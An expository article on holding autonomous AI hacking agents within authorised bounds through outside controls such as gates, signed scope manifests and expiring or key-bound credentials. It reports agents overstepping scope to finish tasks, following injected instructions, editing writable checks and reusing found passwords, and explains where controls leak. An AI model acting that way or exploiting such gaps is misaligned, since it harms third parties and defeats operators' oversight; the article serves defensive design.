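# Externally enforced bounds for autonomous AI cyber operations

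## What it means to limit a hacking agent from outside

In an autonomous cyber operation, an AI agent chooses and carries out the steps of an attack on computer systems without a person approving each one. Much of this work is lawful. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their own systems and report how they did it, and some security firms now sell tests in which an AI agent does most of the work. An intelligence service or a ransomware gang could use the same sort of agent. Whoever runs the agent, called the operator, usually wants it to stay within certain bounds, such as attacking only specified machines, finishing by a deadline, and not taking any server down.

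An operator can put those bounds in two places. An *in-agent limit* sits in the agent's own code, weights or instructions. An *outside limit* sits in a separate system that decides and enforces it, and the operator sets up that system so that the agent should be unable to change the limit. For example, an instruction not to touch the payroll server is an in-agent limit, while a network with no route to that server is an outside limit. Both may work well in ordinary use, but the difference matters when the agent runs into a limit and keeps looking for a way past it, which is roughly what hacking agents are designed to do.

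### The parts of an operation

Suppose a company authorises an agent to test 40 of its machines for 48 hours, sending no more than 5 requests a second. Even a small step of that job involves seven things.

The *model*, a large language model, takes in text and puts out text, and can't reach anything else by itself. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. If the model writes a request for the login page of machine 12, the harness reads that output and starts a *tool*, perhaps a web browser that a program can control. The tool logs in with a *credential*, in this case the password of a test account. Its request crosses a *network* to the *target*, machine 12, and the response is added to the text that the model reads next. The loop then repeats. All this uses *computing power*, often in two places, since the model may run in a provider's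 data centre while the harness and tools run on a rented server. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop as a continuous cycle of planning, acting, reflecting and improving, with memory that may last for a single task or much longer.

An agent that sends 5 requests a second for 48 hours makes 864,000 requests, too many for a person to approve one by one. Lazer and colleagues sort AI systems into five levels of autonomy, and this agent belongs in one of the top two, where the system plans and acts with little or no supervision. They write that most existing controls are designed for systems that run briefly, do one narrow task or have a person in the loop.

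The model depends on six other things, and outside limits work because someone other than the agent can control most of them. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) argues that a filter on the model blocks behaviour at one moment but does not contain an agent that already has an execution environment, with credentials and network paths within reach. The paper also counts the environment where evaluators test such an agent as part of the security boundary, in light of the 2026 incidents in which agents under test reached other organisations' real systems.

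### Limits that the agent carries with it

The simplest in-agent limit is a set of rules written into the agent's instructions. *ATOBench* (2026), a benchmark for penetration-testing agents whose targets feed them false evidence, takes this approach. Its prompt serves as the declaration of scope and includes hard rules against destructive actions, denial of service (flooding a machine until it stops answering), bulk theft of data and anything outside the declared scope. These rules are sensible, but they work only to the extent that the model follows them.

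Programmers have also written limits into fixed code. Stuxnet, a worm that came to light in 2010, was designed to sabotage one kind of industrial control system, probably in Iran. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* of February 2011, the worm fingerprinted the control system before altering anything, and it carried a stop date, 24 June 2012, after which it would infect no further machines. Liam O Murchu of Symantec explained in Defense One's *Stuxnet's kill switch seen as unusual feature* (2012) that the code checked this date against the clock of the infected computer, so the limit depended on the victim's clock. After the date, the code would still run but would stop copying itself to USB sticks. The fingerprint check restricted only the sabotage, not the worm's spread. By late September 2010 Symantec had counted roughly 100,000 infected machines, and it could trace 12,000 infections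 to five organisations.

Stuxnet could not reconsider its limits, because its code compared two dates and acted on the result. An agent built on a language model interprets its limits afresh at every turn and can get them wrong by accident. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) describes "scope creep" as a common failure, in which an aggressive agent follows a redirect or the result of a name lookup to a machine that nobody authorised. A language model may also read the same scope pattern, such as "every subdomain of example.com", differently from one call to the next.

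Other people can also tamper with how the agent interprets its rules. Whatever a target sends back enters the same stream of text as the operator's rules, so a web page can include instructions that the agent may follow. Siddik cites a benchmark in which such planted instructions compromised a GPT-4 agent in about 24 per cent of 1,054 cases. GPT-4 is now an old model, and he cautions that results vary with the harness, the task and the defences. The figure therefore shows that these attacks can work, but it is a poor guide to how often they would work on a current agent.

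A hacking agent tests a machine by working out what its designers assumed and finding where they were wrong. A stop date or a list of forbidden targets also rests on assumptions. The agent can get past such a limit by treating it as another obstacle to finishing the task, even if it has no desire for freedom.

A March 2026 report on "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", meaning systems that could run whole hacking campaigns unsupervised and at least as capably as a criminal group, concludes that technical safeguards alone will probably not suffice against a system whose purpose is to overcome security measures. Much of the current discussion of how to bound such agents starts from this conclusion. But it supports outside limits only indirectly, because it covers technical safeguards of every sort, many of them built into the agent, and the report proposes supplementing them with law,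 policy and international rules. The report relies on built-in safeguards partly because it predicts that many such agents will operate beyond their operator's reach. The claim that a technical limit enforced outside the agent would work better needs separate support.

Instructions to the agent are still useful. *ATOBench* tells the agent to treat everything the target sends as evidence and never as instructions. A network gate cannot apply that rule because it checks only addresses and counts. Nor could a list of permitted addresses protect machine 31 if the machine is on the list but turns out to run medical equipment, whereas an agent that discovers this can leave it alone. The argument for outside limits is only that the most important bounds should not depend solely on the agent's judgement.

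### The same bounds, held outside

The operator of the 40-machine test could set each of its bounds in either place.

| Bound | Carried in the agent | Held outside |
|---|---|---|
| 40 machines | A list in the instructions | A gate that forwards traffic to those 40 addresses only |
| 48 hours | A finishing time that the agent checks | Credentials and network routes that lapse at hour 48 |
| 5 requests a second | An instruction to pause between requests | A gate that counts requests and holds back the sixth |

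The gates in the right-hand column are *enforcement points*, places where a system allows or refuses an action before it takes effect. The *control plane* behind them consists of the systems that issue permissions, keep logs and stop runs, as distinct from the systems the agent works on.

In a real installation, it can be hard to tell whether a limit is inside or outside the agent, especially when it is part of the harness. A scope check written into the harness is an outside limit only if the agent can't edit it. The check is ordinary code, and the model doesn't control how it runs. But if the agent's tools can edit files on the computer where the harness runs, the agent can edit the check, which makes it an in-agent limit even if the operator intended it to be outside.

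### What adapting amounts to

An *adaptive agent* is one that, when blocked, tries other routes, learns from other runs, or interferes with the control itself. A limit must meet different requirements for each of these behaviors.

An agent can try another route within a single run. When the gate refuses a connection to a machine outside the 40 permitted ones, the agent looks for one of the 40 that has its own connection to that machine. Human penetration testers routinely do this, which they call lateral movement, and an agent that could not do it would be of little use.

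Agents can learn across runs only through something that persists, whether a store of memories, notes that parallel agents share, or further training on the results. Suppose a control has a gap that any one run has a 1 per cent chance of finding. If *n* runs search independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which for 100 runs is about 63 per cent. Memory lets every later run start from the gap once any run has found it, whereas without memory run 101 would still have only a 1 per cent chance. A control that stopped an agent 99 times out of 100 in testing may therefore be much weaker than that figure suggests.

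Acting on the control itself means changing the list of permitted machines, the clock or the log, or persuading an engineer to grant an exception. This is sometimes the most advanced of the three, but editing a file left writable takes less skill than finding an indirect path through a network. An operator therefore cannot assume that a mediocre agent will leave the controls alone.

### The reference monitor

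More than fifty years ago, the US Air Force faced a version of this problem when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then, defence had meant a barrier around the machine, with everyone inside cleared for the most secret material it held. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addresses a threat that such a barrier does not stop, a malicious user who has legitimate access and writes programs to seize control of the system. An AI agent with a valid password and a general-purpose computer closely fits this description. Defence against such a user has to be built into whatever controls the running of programs. It must confine each program to the data and programs that an external authority has authorised for the person on whose behalf it runs.

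The panel proposed the *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt to use a file, program or device against a list of what the user may do. One can picture the list as a grid with a row for each subject, such as a user or program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell shows the permitted kinds of access. The 40-machine test would need one row, with entries in 40 columns and blanks elsewhere.

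Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, programs must pass through it every time, and it must be small enough that people can analyse and test it completely. He then compared a real system with these requirements, a Honeywell computer running an operating system called GCOS III. Its hardware kept each program inside its own area of memory, but suspended that check whenever the system's supervisor program acted on a user's behalf, so programs did not always pass through it. If the supervisor itself counted as the mechanism, then the mechanism ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to verify. Nor was the system tamper-proof, since teams hired to break in had repeatedly succeeded.

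### Four tests for an outside limit

Two of the requirements turn directly into questions about an agent.

*Can the agent alter the control?* This is tamper-proofing, and in recent work it tends to appear as a premise. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) describes a monitor that hands out leases, permissions that lapse at a set time unless someone renews them, and proves a bound on what an agent can do under them:

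Effects(π) ⊆ ⋃ Scope(L), taken over every lease L granted in the run π.

The formula means that everything the agent brings about during a run falls within the scope of some lease it held. This strong guarantee rests on several assumptions, including "monitor integrity", which means that nothing the agent does changes the monitor, its store of leases or its log. Because the proof assumes this, an operator must establish separately that the agent cannot alter the control. The same paper illustrates a second gap in the bound. An agent may read a secret under one lease and send a message under another, with each effect in scope, and the formula alone does not rule out a message that contains the secret.

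A control may work correctly and still fail to limit an agent if the agent can act without going through it. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) reports an example from its developers' tests of their own software. A signed token stated which machines the agent might test. The software rejected altered tokens, recognised expired ones, and dropped an unauthorised machine from the agent's scope, all as designed. But when the developers started a run whose *main* target lay outside the token's grant, the software carried out reconnaissance against it anyway and logged the start of the engagement as allowed. The developers found this gap through a routine acceptance test, without an agent searching for it, which suggests that a less careful team could easily have shipped the same flaw.

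Smallness matters only because it determines whether anyone can know the answers to the other questions. An operator can read all of a gate that does one job in a few hundred lines. If the rules are scattered through a large harness, the operator can only run tests, and tests that find nothing prove little, as Anderson remarked of the break-in teams of his day.

His monitor guarded objects inside one computer, and he explicitly left user identification, physical security, protected communications and working hardware to other measures. An agent on a network raises two more questions.

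*Can the agent replace what the control withholds?* In the 1972 model, a user whom the monitor refused a file could not get it elsewhere. A hacking agent often can find a substitute. If the operator withholds a password, another one that works may be in a configuration file on machine 12. If one provider withdraws computing power, others sell it, and some of it is poorly guarded. Siddik treats credential chaining as its own class of vulnerability. The question is awkward because the answer hardly depends on the quality of the control. A perfect control achieves little if it withholds something common, while a fairly crude one may be enough if the agent needs a particular cryptographic key that exists in one place.

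Some external controls give an agent time to do harm before they act. A reference monitor largely avoids this problem because it decides before each access. Many other useful controls act later, such as an alarm that a person has to notice or a password cancellation that takes time to reach every machine. If ten minutes pass between the alarm and the stop, an agent making 5 requests a second sends 3,000 more. Harm is not proportional to the number of requests, however. A rate limit greatly slows an agent that is guessing passwords, but it does almost nothing to stop a single command that deletes a database.

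All four questions assume that someone has specified exactly what the agent may do, but ordinary authorisations are rarely that precise. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) works from a typical engagement letter: test every subdomain of the client's domain, use only the two kinds of web request that fetch information, leave local files alone and start no new processes. These terms leave unclear how to treat a redirect to another domain and how to count requests that are bundled together. The 40-machine test has the same problem. Its limit of "5 requests a second" allows 864,000 requests if it covers the whole job, but 34.6 million if it applies to each machine separately. No gate can enforce the limit until someone decides which reading is meant.

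## Writing the authorised scope so that a machine can check it

A *scope manifest* records such decisions in a signed, machine-readable list of permitted targets, actions and data, with an expiry time. The gates read it instead of the engagement letter. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares the 2026 incidents involving agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and proposes a manifest for every run. The natural-language instructions would remain, but would not serve as the boundary.

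There is good evidence that instructions alone are a weak boundary. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 30 hacking tasks in which an agent could reach the goal only by breaking the stated scope. Depending on the model, agents stayed in scope in 34.4 to 86.7 per cent of runs. The model that stayed in scope most often solved only 12.2 per cent of the tasks with no scope to respect, so it may have complied partly because it lacked the skill to do otherwise. But capability doesn't explain all the differences between models, since Claude Opus 4.8 solved more tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and still stayed in scope about twice as often (70.0 against 34.4 per cent). Writing the scope as a formal brief with numbered rules instead of a casual message made no consistent difference.

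These figures probably overstate how often agents would stray in ordinary work, where a permitted route to the goal usually exists. The AI judge that found most of the violations also flagged too many runs. A human expert checked 50 of the flagged runs and confirmed violations in 36.

Raftari's first hypothesis is that machine-enforced scope will lead to fewer unauthorised external actions than written instructions alone. That seems very likely, but *ScopeBench* measured only the written instructions, and Raftari says that his framework "has not yet been empirically validated", so all seven of his hypotheses remain unconfirmed.

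### The fields of a manifest

For the 40-machine test, a manifest might look like this:

```
engagement:   PT-0417, run 1
client:       Example Ltd
operator:     Northgate Testing
responsible:  head of testing, on call throughout
targets:      203.0.113.1 to 203.0.113.40, web ports only
forbidden:    payroll.example.com
actions:      fetch pages, submit forms, log in with test accounts
              machine 7: fetch pages only
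data:         test records may go to the operator's dashboard
              nothing may go anywhere else
budget:       5 requests a second over the whole job
              864,000 requests in total
valid:        2 Nov 2026 09:00 UTC to 4 Nov 2026 09:00 UTC
if blocked:   report, ask for review, or end the run
signature:    made with the client's private key
```

The budget line settles the question of what "5 requests a second" covers. The other lines involve choices too.

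A gate that refuses everything outside the 40 addresses hardly needs a list of forbidden destinations. The list becomes useful when the client writes the targets as a pattern, such as every subdomain of example.com, and wants to make an exception. In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, a prohibition always overrides a permission, so widening the pattern later can't accidentally cancel the exception.

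The data line is the hardest to enforce. The monitor in *Alignment Contracts* checks where each declared class of data is going, but it does not inspect the content of messages. If a tool labels a customer's record as a test record, the monitor lets it through.

Raftari asks that the responsible person approve the scope, know how to observe the agent's actions and have a practical means of stopping them. Someone who is asleep for 16 of the 48 hours can't observe or stop the agent during that time, so the example names a role with an on-call rota.

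The signature should show that the client, and not just the operator, agreed to the terms. The token in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* does not yet show this. It relies on a secret that the signer and the checker share, so an operator who can check an authorisation can also forge one. The paper recommends that the client sign with a private key and the harness check the signature with the matching public key. It also adds a one-time number that prevents reuse and fields that tie the authorisation to one harness. Both matter once the manifest becomes a token that the agent's tools present.

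### Checking a single request

Raftari's rule for a proposed action *a* is a product of four factors:

Allow(a) = 1[a ∈ A] · 1[resource(a) ∈ W] · 1[risk(a) < τ] · 1[q = valid]

Each factor is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. *A* is the set of permitted actions, *W* is the list of permitted resources, τ is a risk threshold, and *q* is the authorisation lease. If any factor is 0, the product is 0 and the gate blocks the action.

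Suppose the operator scores risk from 0 to 1, sets τ at 0.5 and gives fetching a page a score of 0.1. At hour 20 the agent asks to fetch the login page of machine 12. The action and the machine are both on the list, the risk is below τ and the lease is valid, so the product is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 and the request goes out. Machine 12 replies with a redirect to a login server that belongs to a partner company, and the agent asks to follow it. Only the resource has changed, but the new one is not on the list, so the product is 1 × 0 × 1 × 1 = 0 and the request does not go out, despite its low risk score.

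Raftari does not say how to score the risk of a single action, so whoever builds the gate must work that out. He describes his formula for the risk of a whole evaluation as a research specification, not a calibrated predictor. For industrial equipment, one possible approach is the software in *From Capability to Assurance*, which adds up scores for the action, the asset, the protocol, the level of privilege and how far damage could spread. The aim is to block disruptive commands while still letting the agent read settings.

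The rule also checks the action and the resource separately. Submitting a form is a permitted action and machine 7 is a permitted resource, so a literal reading of the rule would let the agent submit a form to machine 7, even though the manifest forbids that. The gate has to check the action and the resource as a pair.

To enforce a budget, a gate also has to keep track of earlier requests. *Alignment Contracts* includes a running total in its test of each request and gives a computer-checked proof that the monitor never lets a run exceed the budget. The proof does not cover per-second limits or time windows, which are two of the three bounds in the running example. A gate can enforce both fairly easily, but the operator has to confirm by testing that it does.

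### What a monitor can enforce in principle

Even a perfect gate can enforce only certain kinds of rule. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which kinds can be enforced by mechanisms, such as reference monitors and firewalls, that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule.

He showed that such a mechanism can enforce only *safety properties*, rules which say that some bad thing never happens. Write Γ for the set of acceptable runs, σ for a run and σ[..i] for its first *i* steps. Γ is a safety property if

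σ ∉ Γ ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ

where τ now stands for any continuation. In words, every unacceptable run has a point after which nothing could make it acceptable again. The monitor has to stop the run before it reaches that point. Schneider's example is a rule against sending any message after reading a file. The monitor needs to remember only whether the program has read a file yet, and if it has, the monitor refuses the next attempt to send.

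A monitor cannot, however, enforce a rule that requires something good to happen. Schneider imagines a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before delivering, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can do nothing at all. A penetration test has the same problem with a term such as "delete every test account before finishing". A gate can refuse all other work until the agent deletes the accounts, but if the agent does nothing, they stay. Stopping the run removes any chance that the agent will delete them. An operator who needs the accounts gone should have a separate program delete them.

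"No server may be down for more than 30 seconds" is a safety property, because once a server has been down for 31 seconds, nothing later in the run can undo the violation. But Schneider points out that a monitor can't enforce a time limit like this, because it can stop the program but can't stop time from passing. If the agent has crashed machine 12, halting the agent doesn't bring the machine back. The operator can only forbid the requests most likely to crash it.

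Like Anderson's reference monitor, Schneider's monitor must be tamper-proof and observe every step. Its definitions must also match the real system. A rule against sending messages works only if someone has identified every way the program can send one, and some of those may be deep in the system.

If the engagement letter says "do not harm third parties", a gate cannot check this directly. The harm comes after the request, often on a machine that the gate does not monitor, and the request does not show whose data it will affect. It also does not show the agent's purpose. Two agents could send identical requests for a customer's record, one to confirm a flaw and the other to sell the record.

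The operator can instead enforce stricter rules about things the gate does observe: contact only these 40 addresses, change no records, send reports only to the dashboard. Schneider notes that a monitor which enforces a stricter rule also enforces any weaker rule that follows from it, though it also refuses some harmless actions. But "do not harm third parties" doesn't quite follow from these three rules. For example, machine 12 may host another firm's web shop, which slows down under the test. Only someone who knows the client's systems can find such gaps, and the agent has to use its own judgement to handle any that person misses.

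### Deciding which machine is which

The manifest above identifies its targets by network address. A gate can check an address easily because every packet carries one, but an address shows where a machine is, not who owns it. Cloud companies reassign addresses between customers. If the client gives up machine 12 at hour 20 and another customer receives its address, a test using a list fixed at the start could target that customer for the remaining 28 hours.

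A name such as shop.example.com follows the machine to a new address. But it may also lead somewhere unexpected, such as a content delivery network, which serves many customers' websites from shared machines. *Alignment Contracts* therefore translates names into addresses under fixed rules for handling aliases, and rejects private addresses unless the client has listed them. It keeps each result for a set interval and treats any later change as a new question of scope. With an hourly check, the stranger's exposure falls to about an hour, provided the client has updated its own records.

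A security certificate shows that whoever runs the machine could satisfy an issuing authority that they controlled the name. That helps to detect an impostor, but it doesn't prove that the client owns the machine or may authorise an attack on it. For stronger evidence, the operator can ask the client to place a random string on each machine and have the gate read it before testing starts. This shows that the client controlled the machine, but only at that moment, so the gate should repeat the check during the run. Even repeated checks don't establish the right to consent. For example, a firm that rents space on a shared server can place the string there but has no authority to permit attacks on the server's other tenants.

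If a machine hosts several sites, the manifest should name the particular site that is in scope, and the gate must then identify which site each request is for. A gate that receives only encrypted traffic may not be able to do this, so it may have to be placed where the request is still readable. Even then, a flaw in the software that the sites share would expose every tenant, so it may be safest to leave the machine out of scope.

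No single identifier is good enough, so a careful operator would require several to agree. Raftari adds a search for real systems whose names match those of the test targets, because in some of the 2026 incidents a fictional target shared its name with a real organisation. *From Capability to Assurance* lists twelve cases that a gate must refuse, including a name whose address changes during the run and an address written in an unusual notation. Its developers have so far run only some of these cases, mostly checks on the token itself.

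### Machines and passwords found during the run

An agent that does its job well will keep finding things that the manifest does not mention. *From Capability to Assurance* sets the rule that events during a run may narrow the scope but never widen it. If the agent discovers that machine 31 runs medical equipment, the operator can remove that machine from scope at once. If it discovers a forty-first machine, that machine stays out of scope until the client signs a new manifest.

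Patterns make this less clear-cut, because a new machine may already match one. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* proposes a small model that estimates the probability that a machine is in scope and refers doubtful cases to a person. For example, if the scope covers all of example.com except staging.example.com and the agent finds internal-staging.example.com, the model might return a probability of 0.55 and leave the decision to a person. The model always returns the same result for the same input, which makes its decisions easier to audit, but it can still be consistently wrong.

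Raftari argues that having a credential does not confer authority to use it. Under the example manifest, the agent may log in only with its test accounts, so it should report a password it finds on machine 12 but not use it. This makes the test less realistic, since a real intruder would use the password, and the client may want to know how far an intruder could get with it. The client can permit the use of found passwords in advance, but only on the 40 machines. Either way, the gate must be able to identify which credential a request carries.

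### Reach and authority

So far the manifest has mostly covered *reach*, meaning what the agent can contact. *Authority* is what the agent may do there, and an agent can exceed it without leaving the permitted machines.

CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition for AI security, describes a consumer agent that was booking a gym class. It had proper access to the gym's booking service and used it to cancel a stranger's reservation without being asked. Its permission specified which function of the service it could call but not whose bookings it could change. CoSAI proposes tying each permission to who is acting, what they are doing, to which resource and under what conditions. The service itself should also have refused the cancellation, but a penetration test examines the target's own checks, so the operator can't rely on them.

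Actions that are in scope can be very similar to actions that are not. In one *ScopeBench* task, the agent has an ordinary account on a helpdesk website and must find out whether that account can read a restricted ticket. Trying to open the ticket is in scope, but changing its owner is not. The site has an internal function that reassigns tickets, and an agent that uses it can then read the ticket normally. The request to open the ticket and the request to reassign it go to the same machine from the same account.

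They even use the same kind of web request, one meant only for fetching information. The example contract in *Alignment Contracts* permits that kind of request and does not record the page requested, so a monitor that followed it would have allowed the reassignment. The contract relies on the false assumption that fetching something never changes anything. To enforce this boundary, the manifest would have to name the website's permitted functions, and someone would have to learn what each one does. That is a lot of work for 40 different machines, so it makes sense to start with functions that alter records, move money or send messages.

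### A permitted way to stop

Sometimes the agent can't finish the job within its scope. Every task in *ScopeBench* was designed this way, and agents often went outside their scope. *The Troy Moment* (2026), which tests agents on impossible tasks, describes persistence as a central precursor of rule-breaking, because an agent that keeps optimising after the legitimate routes run out may start searching for a loophole. Raftari concludes that the agent needs an authorised way to stop, such as declining the task, reporting that it is blocked, asking for help or terminating the run.

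*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) measured the problem in coding agents that faced obstacles they couldn't remove. After gathering enough evidence to recognise the obstacle, agents made 38.9 more tool calls on average, and 34.0 per cent of runs continued to the 80-step limit. Giving the agents a tool for referring the obstacle to a person substantially reduced this behaviour overall, but some models barely used the tool. One Qwen model filed a ticket in only 19.7 per cent of the runs with a lasting obstacle.

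The tool's wording should make clear that reporting a problem is acceptable. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) tells its agents that escalating a task does not count as failing it, and that a human reviewer will investigate each report. In the 40-machine test, the report should go only to the operator's dashboard and remain available after the agent uses up its request budget.

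Since some models ignore the exit, the gate needs its own rule. Raftari would force a review after repeated failures, or when it is unclear whether a target is real or simulated. A monitor can enforce such a rule. For example, the gate could block everything except the report after 20 refusals. The gate can't make the agent write a useful report, so it should also alert the responsible person directly.

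An easy exit may also lead agents to give up too soon. *Knowing When to Stop* found a risk that agents encouraged to escalate would hand over faults they could have fixed. Raftari's second hypothesis is that an exit triggered by repeated failure will reduce boundary probing on unsolved tasks without much loss on solvable ones. He has not tested it, and the results from coding agents make the claim about solvable tasks doubtful. A penetration tester fails many times before finding a way in, so an operator who sets the threshold at 20 refusals should count only requests the gate refused, not attacks the target withstood.

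## Issuing credentials that expire and work only for the task

A manifest restricts an agent only where a system checks it, and login is one of the most useful places to check. If the 40 machines accept only credentials issued for this run and set to expire at hour 48, the agent's logins stop working then, whatever the agent does.

Agents today rarely use credentials that expire and work only for the task. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools. Of these, 53 per cent relied on fixed keys or personal tokens, and only 8.5 per cent used OAuth, the usual standard for granting limited access to a web service. A fixed key keeps working after the task ends, often gives access to far more than the task needs, and works for anyone who copies it.

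### One credential from request to expiry

At hour 20 the agent needs to log in to machine 12. The harness requests a credential from the *issuer*, a service in the control plane that decides what access to grant and signs the credential. *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock's design from the network company Cloudflare, has the issuer start with a template that a person approved before the run. The issuer removes anything that the person behind the run isn't allowed to do, then applies the resource owner's rules. The agent may request less access than this leaves, but never more.

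For machine 12, the credential might look like this:

```
issuer:     Example Ltd
run:        PT-0417, run 1
holder:     Northgate's agent, for the head of testing
valid at:   203.0.113.12
account:    test-03
actions:    fetch pages, submit forms
issued:     3 Nov 2026 05:00 UTC
expires:    3 Nov 2026 05:15 UTC
key:        fingerprint of the harness's public key
signature:  made with the issuer's private key
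```

Here the client runs the issuer, so it can cut the agent off without waiting for the operator.

Machine 12 verifies the signature with the issuer's public key. It then checks that the token is for machine 12, that the current time falls between the two timestamps, and that the action is on the list. It also uses the key line to check that the sender holds the matching private key.

Shortly before 05:15, the harness requests a new token. The issuer checks the manifest again and can refuse. It must never issue a token that expires after the manifest does, so a token requested at 08:50 on the last morning lasts ten minutes instead of fifteen.

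Access opened with a token can continue after the token expires. Many websites start a session at login with its own credential, often a cookie that lasts for hours. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises security teams to account for such leftover sessions and tokens, and to treat stopping an agent and cancelling its credentials as separate operations. Another service may still hold a working token after the agent stops, and work already under way may continue after the token is cancelled. Before the 40-machine test, someone should confirm that machine 12 closes a session when the token that opened it expires.

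### What a copied credential is worth

A credential that an agent can read may end up in its logs, its notes or any messages it sends to other agents, so it makes sense to plan for copies.

A *bearer token* works for whoever holds it, as do passwords, most cookies and most API keys. A copy works as well as the original, from any computer, until it expires. The copy may even allow more than the original, because the gate's limit of 5 requests a second covers only traffic that passes through the gate.

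A *key-bound token* works only with proof that the sender holds a particular cryptographic key. Two internet standards describe how to do this. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705), by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, ties the proof to the encrypted connection. Usually only the server presents a certificate when a connection starts, but here the harness also presents one and proves that it has the private key. The issuer has already written a fingerprint of the harness's certificate into the token, and machine 12 must reject the request if the fingerprint doesn't match the certificate presented.

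*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (RFC 9449; Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) attaches the proof to each request instead. The harness signs a short statement every time it uses the token. The statement contains the type of request, the web address without its query part, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.

A copied token can't be used on its own under either standard. With RFC 9449, someone who also copies a signed statement may be able to reuse it at the same address for a few seconds or minutes, unless the server keeps a record of the numbers it has received. Anyone who can get statements signed can also prepare a batch in advance with later dates. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares them on a bank computer and uses them elsewhere, out of reach of the bank's audit. Servers can prevent this by requiring each statement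 to include a recent, unpredictable value that they supplied.

The choice of standard also affects the gate. A gate that decrypts traffic ends the harness's connection and opens its own, so with RFC 8705 the gate would need the certificate's private key. RFC 9449's statements travel inside the request, so they pass through the gate unchanged, but they don't protect the request's body.

A *credential broker* holds the secrets and uses them for the agent, so the agent never sees them. The harness sends a request with no password, the broker adds the password, and machine 12 receives an ordinary login. This works even with old machines that accept only passwords, so Ganesan keeps a broker as the fallback for services that support nothing better. The broker should also keep the session cookie, because passing it back would give the agent a bearer token.

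| Credential | Worth of a copy on another computer | Misuse from the agent's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer token | Full value until it expires | Possible |
| Key-bound token | None without the key or statements signed in advance | Possible while the agent can get requests signed |
| Secret held by a broker | The agent has nothing to copy | Possible for anything the broker will do |

None of the three prevents someone from misusing a credential where it is kept. Special hardware can stop anyone from exporting a private key, but Fett and colleagues point out that an attacker who runs code where the client runs can still get new statements signed while the client is online. If the agent's tools run on the same computer as the harness, the signing key should therefore be kept elsewhere, in a service that checks what it signs.

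### Credentials that a holder can narrow but not widen

A system can store Anderson's grid of subjects and objects by keeping a list with each file of who may use it, or a list with each program of what the program may use. *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1965; published in a journal in 1966) took the second approach. Each entry in a program's list is a *capability*, which identifies one object and the permitted kinds of access. Holding the capability gives the program the right to use the object. The system kept these lists where programs could not edit them, so no program could write itself a new capability.

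An agent can edit the text of any token it holds, so a token sent over a network needs cryptography that makes edits detectable. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token with this protection that also lets its holder add restrictions, called caveats.

The method uses a *keyed hash*, a function H(k, m) that turns a key *k* and a message *m* into a short code. Without the key, nobody can compute the right code. To make a token for machine 12, the issuer takes a secret key *k* and computes

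t₀ = H(k, "PT-0417, run 1")

t₁ = H(t₀, "machine 12 only")

t₂ = H(t₁, "expires 05:15")

Each result becomes the key for the next step. The issuer hands out the three pieces of text along with t₂ and keeps k, t₀ and t₁ secret.

Now suppose the harness wants to give a helper agent a weaker version. It computes

t₃ = H(t₂, "fetch pages only")

and passes on the four pieces of text with t₃. It doesn't need to contact the issuer. Machine 12 knows *k*, so it can run through the whole chain and compare its result with t₃. If the helper deletes "fetch pages only", machine 12 will arrive at t₂ instead and refuse the token. The helper would have to supply t₂ itself, and it can't work backwards from t₃ to t₂ without breaking the hash function. As Hacking Distributed (2014) put it, adding a caveat is easy and removing one is impossible.

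Adding a caveat can't widen the token either, because a request has to satisfy all of them:

Permitted(c₁, …, cₙ) = Permitted(c₁) ∩ … ∩ Permitted(cₙ)

The helper cannot extend its access by adding "expires tomorrow" to a macaroon. If a macaroon has several expiry times, the earliest one counts, according to Madden (2024), who describes how to use macaroons with OAuth.

A restriction on a token is "impossible to remove" only for someone who never had the wider token. An agent that narrows its own token for a helper still has the original. To limit the agent itself, the harness must narrow the token before giving it to the agent.

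The check is very short, as Anderson wanted such checks to be. *Macaroons Escalated Quickly*, a blog post from the hosting company Fly.io, includes a version that repeats the hash in a loop and compares the result. But the loop establishes only that nobody has altered the caveats. Separate code has to compare "expires 05:15" with the clock, and if a programmer leaves that code out, every expired macaroon will pass.

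Macaroons pose a further problem in penetration tests. Machine 12 needs *k* to check a macaroon, but anyone who has *k* can also make one, and the agent's job is to break into machine 12. If all 40 machines share a key, an agent that breaks into one can issue itself tokens for the other 39. The operator can prevent this by giving each machine its own key, or by having the issuer check macaroons on a machine that is not a target. A token signed with a private key, like the one in the example above, avoids the problem altogether, but the harness must then go back to the issuer for a narrower version.

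Macaroons are also bearer tokens unless a caveat ties them to a key, and Madden notes that they have no formal standard.

### How long a cancelled credential keeps working

Suppose the client cancels the agent's access at hour 20. Campbell and colleagues describe two ways for a machine to validate a token. It can check a self-contained token locally, or query the issuer for the token's current state. If it only checks locally, the token will work until it expires. Querying the issuer reveals the cancellation, but machines usually cache the response for a while to avoid a query on every request, so the cancellation may not take effect immediately.

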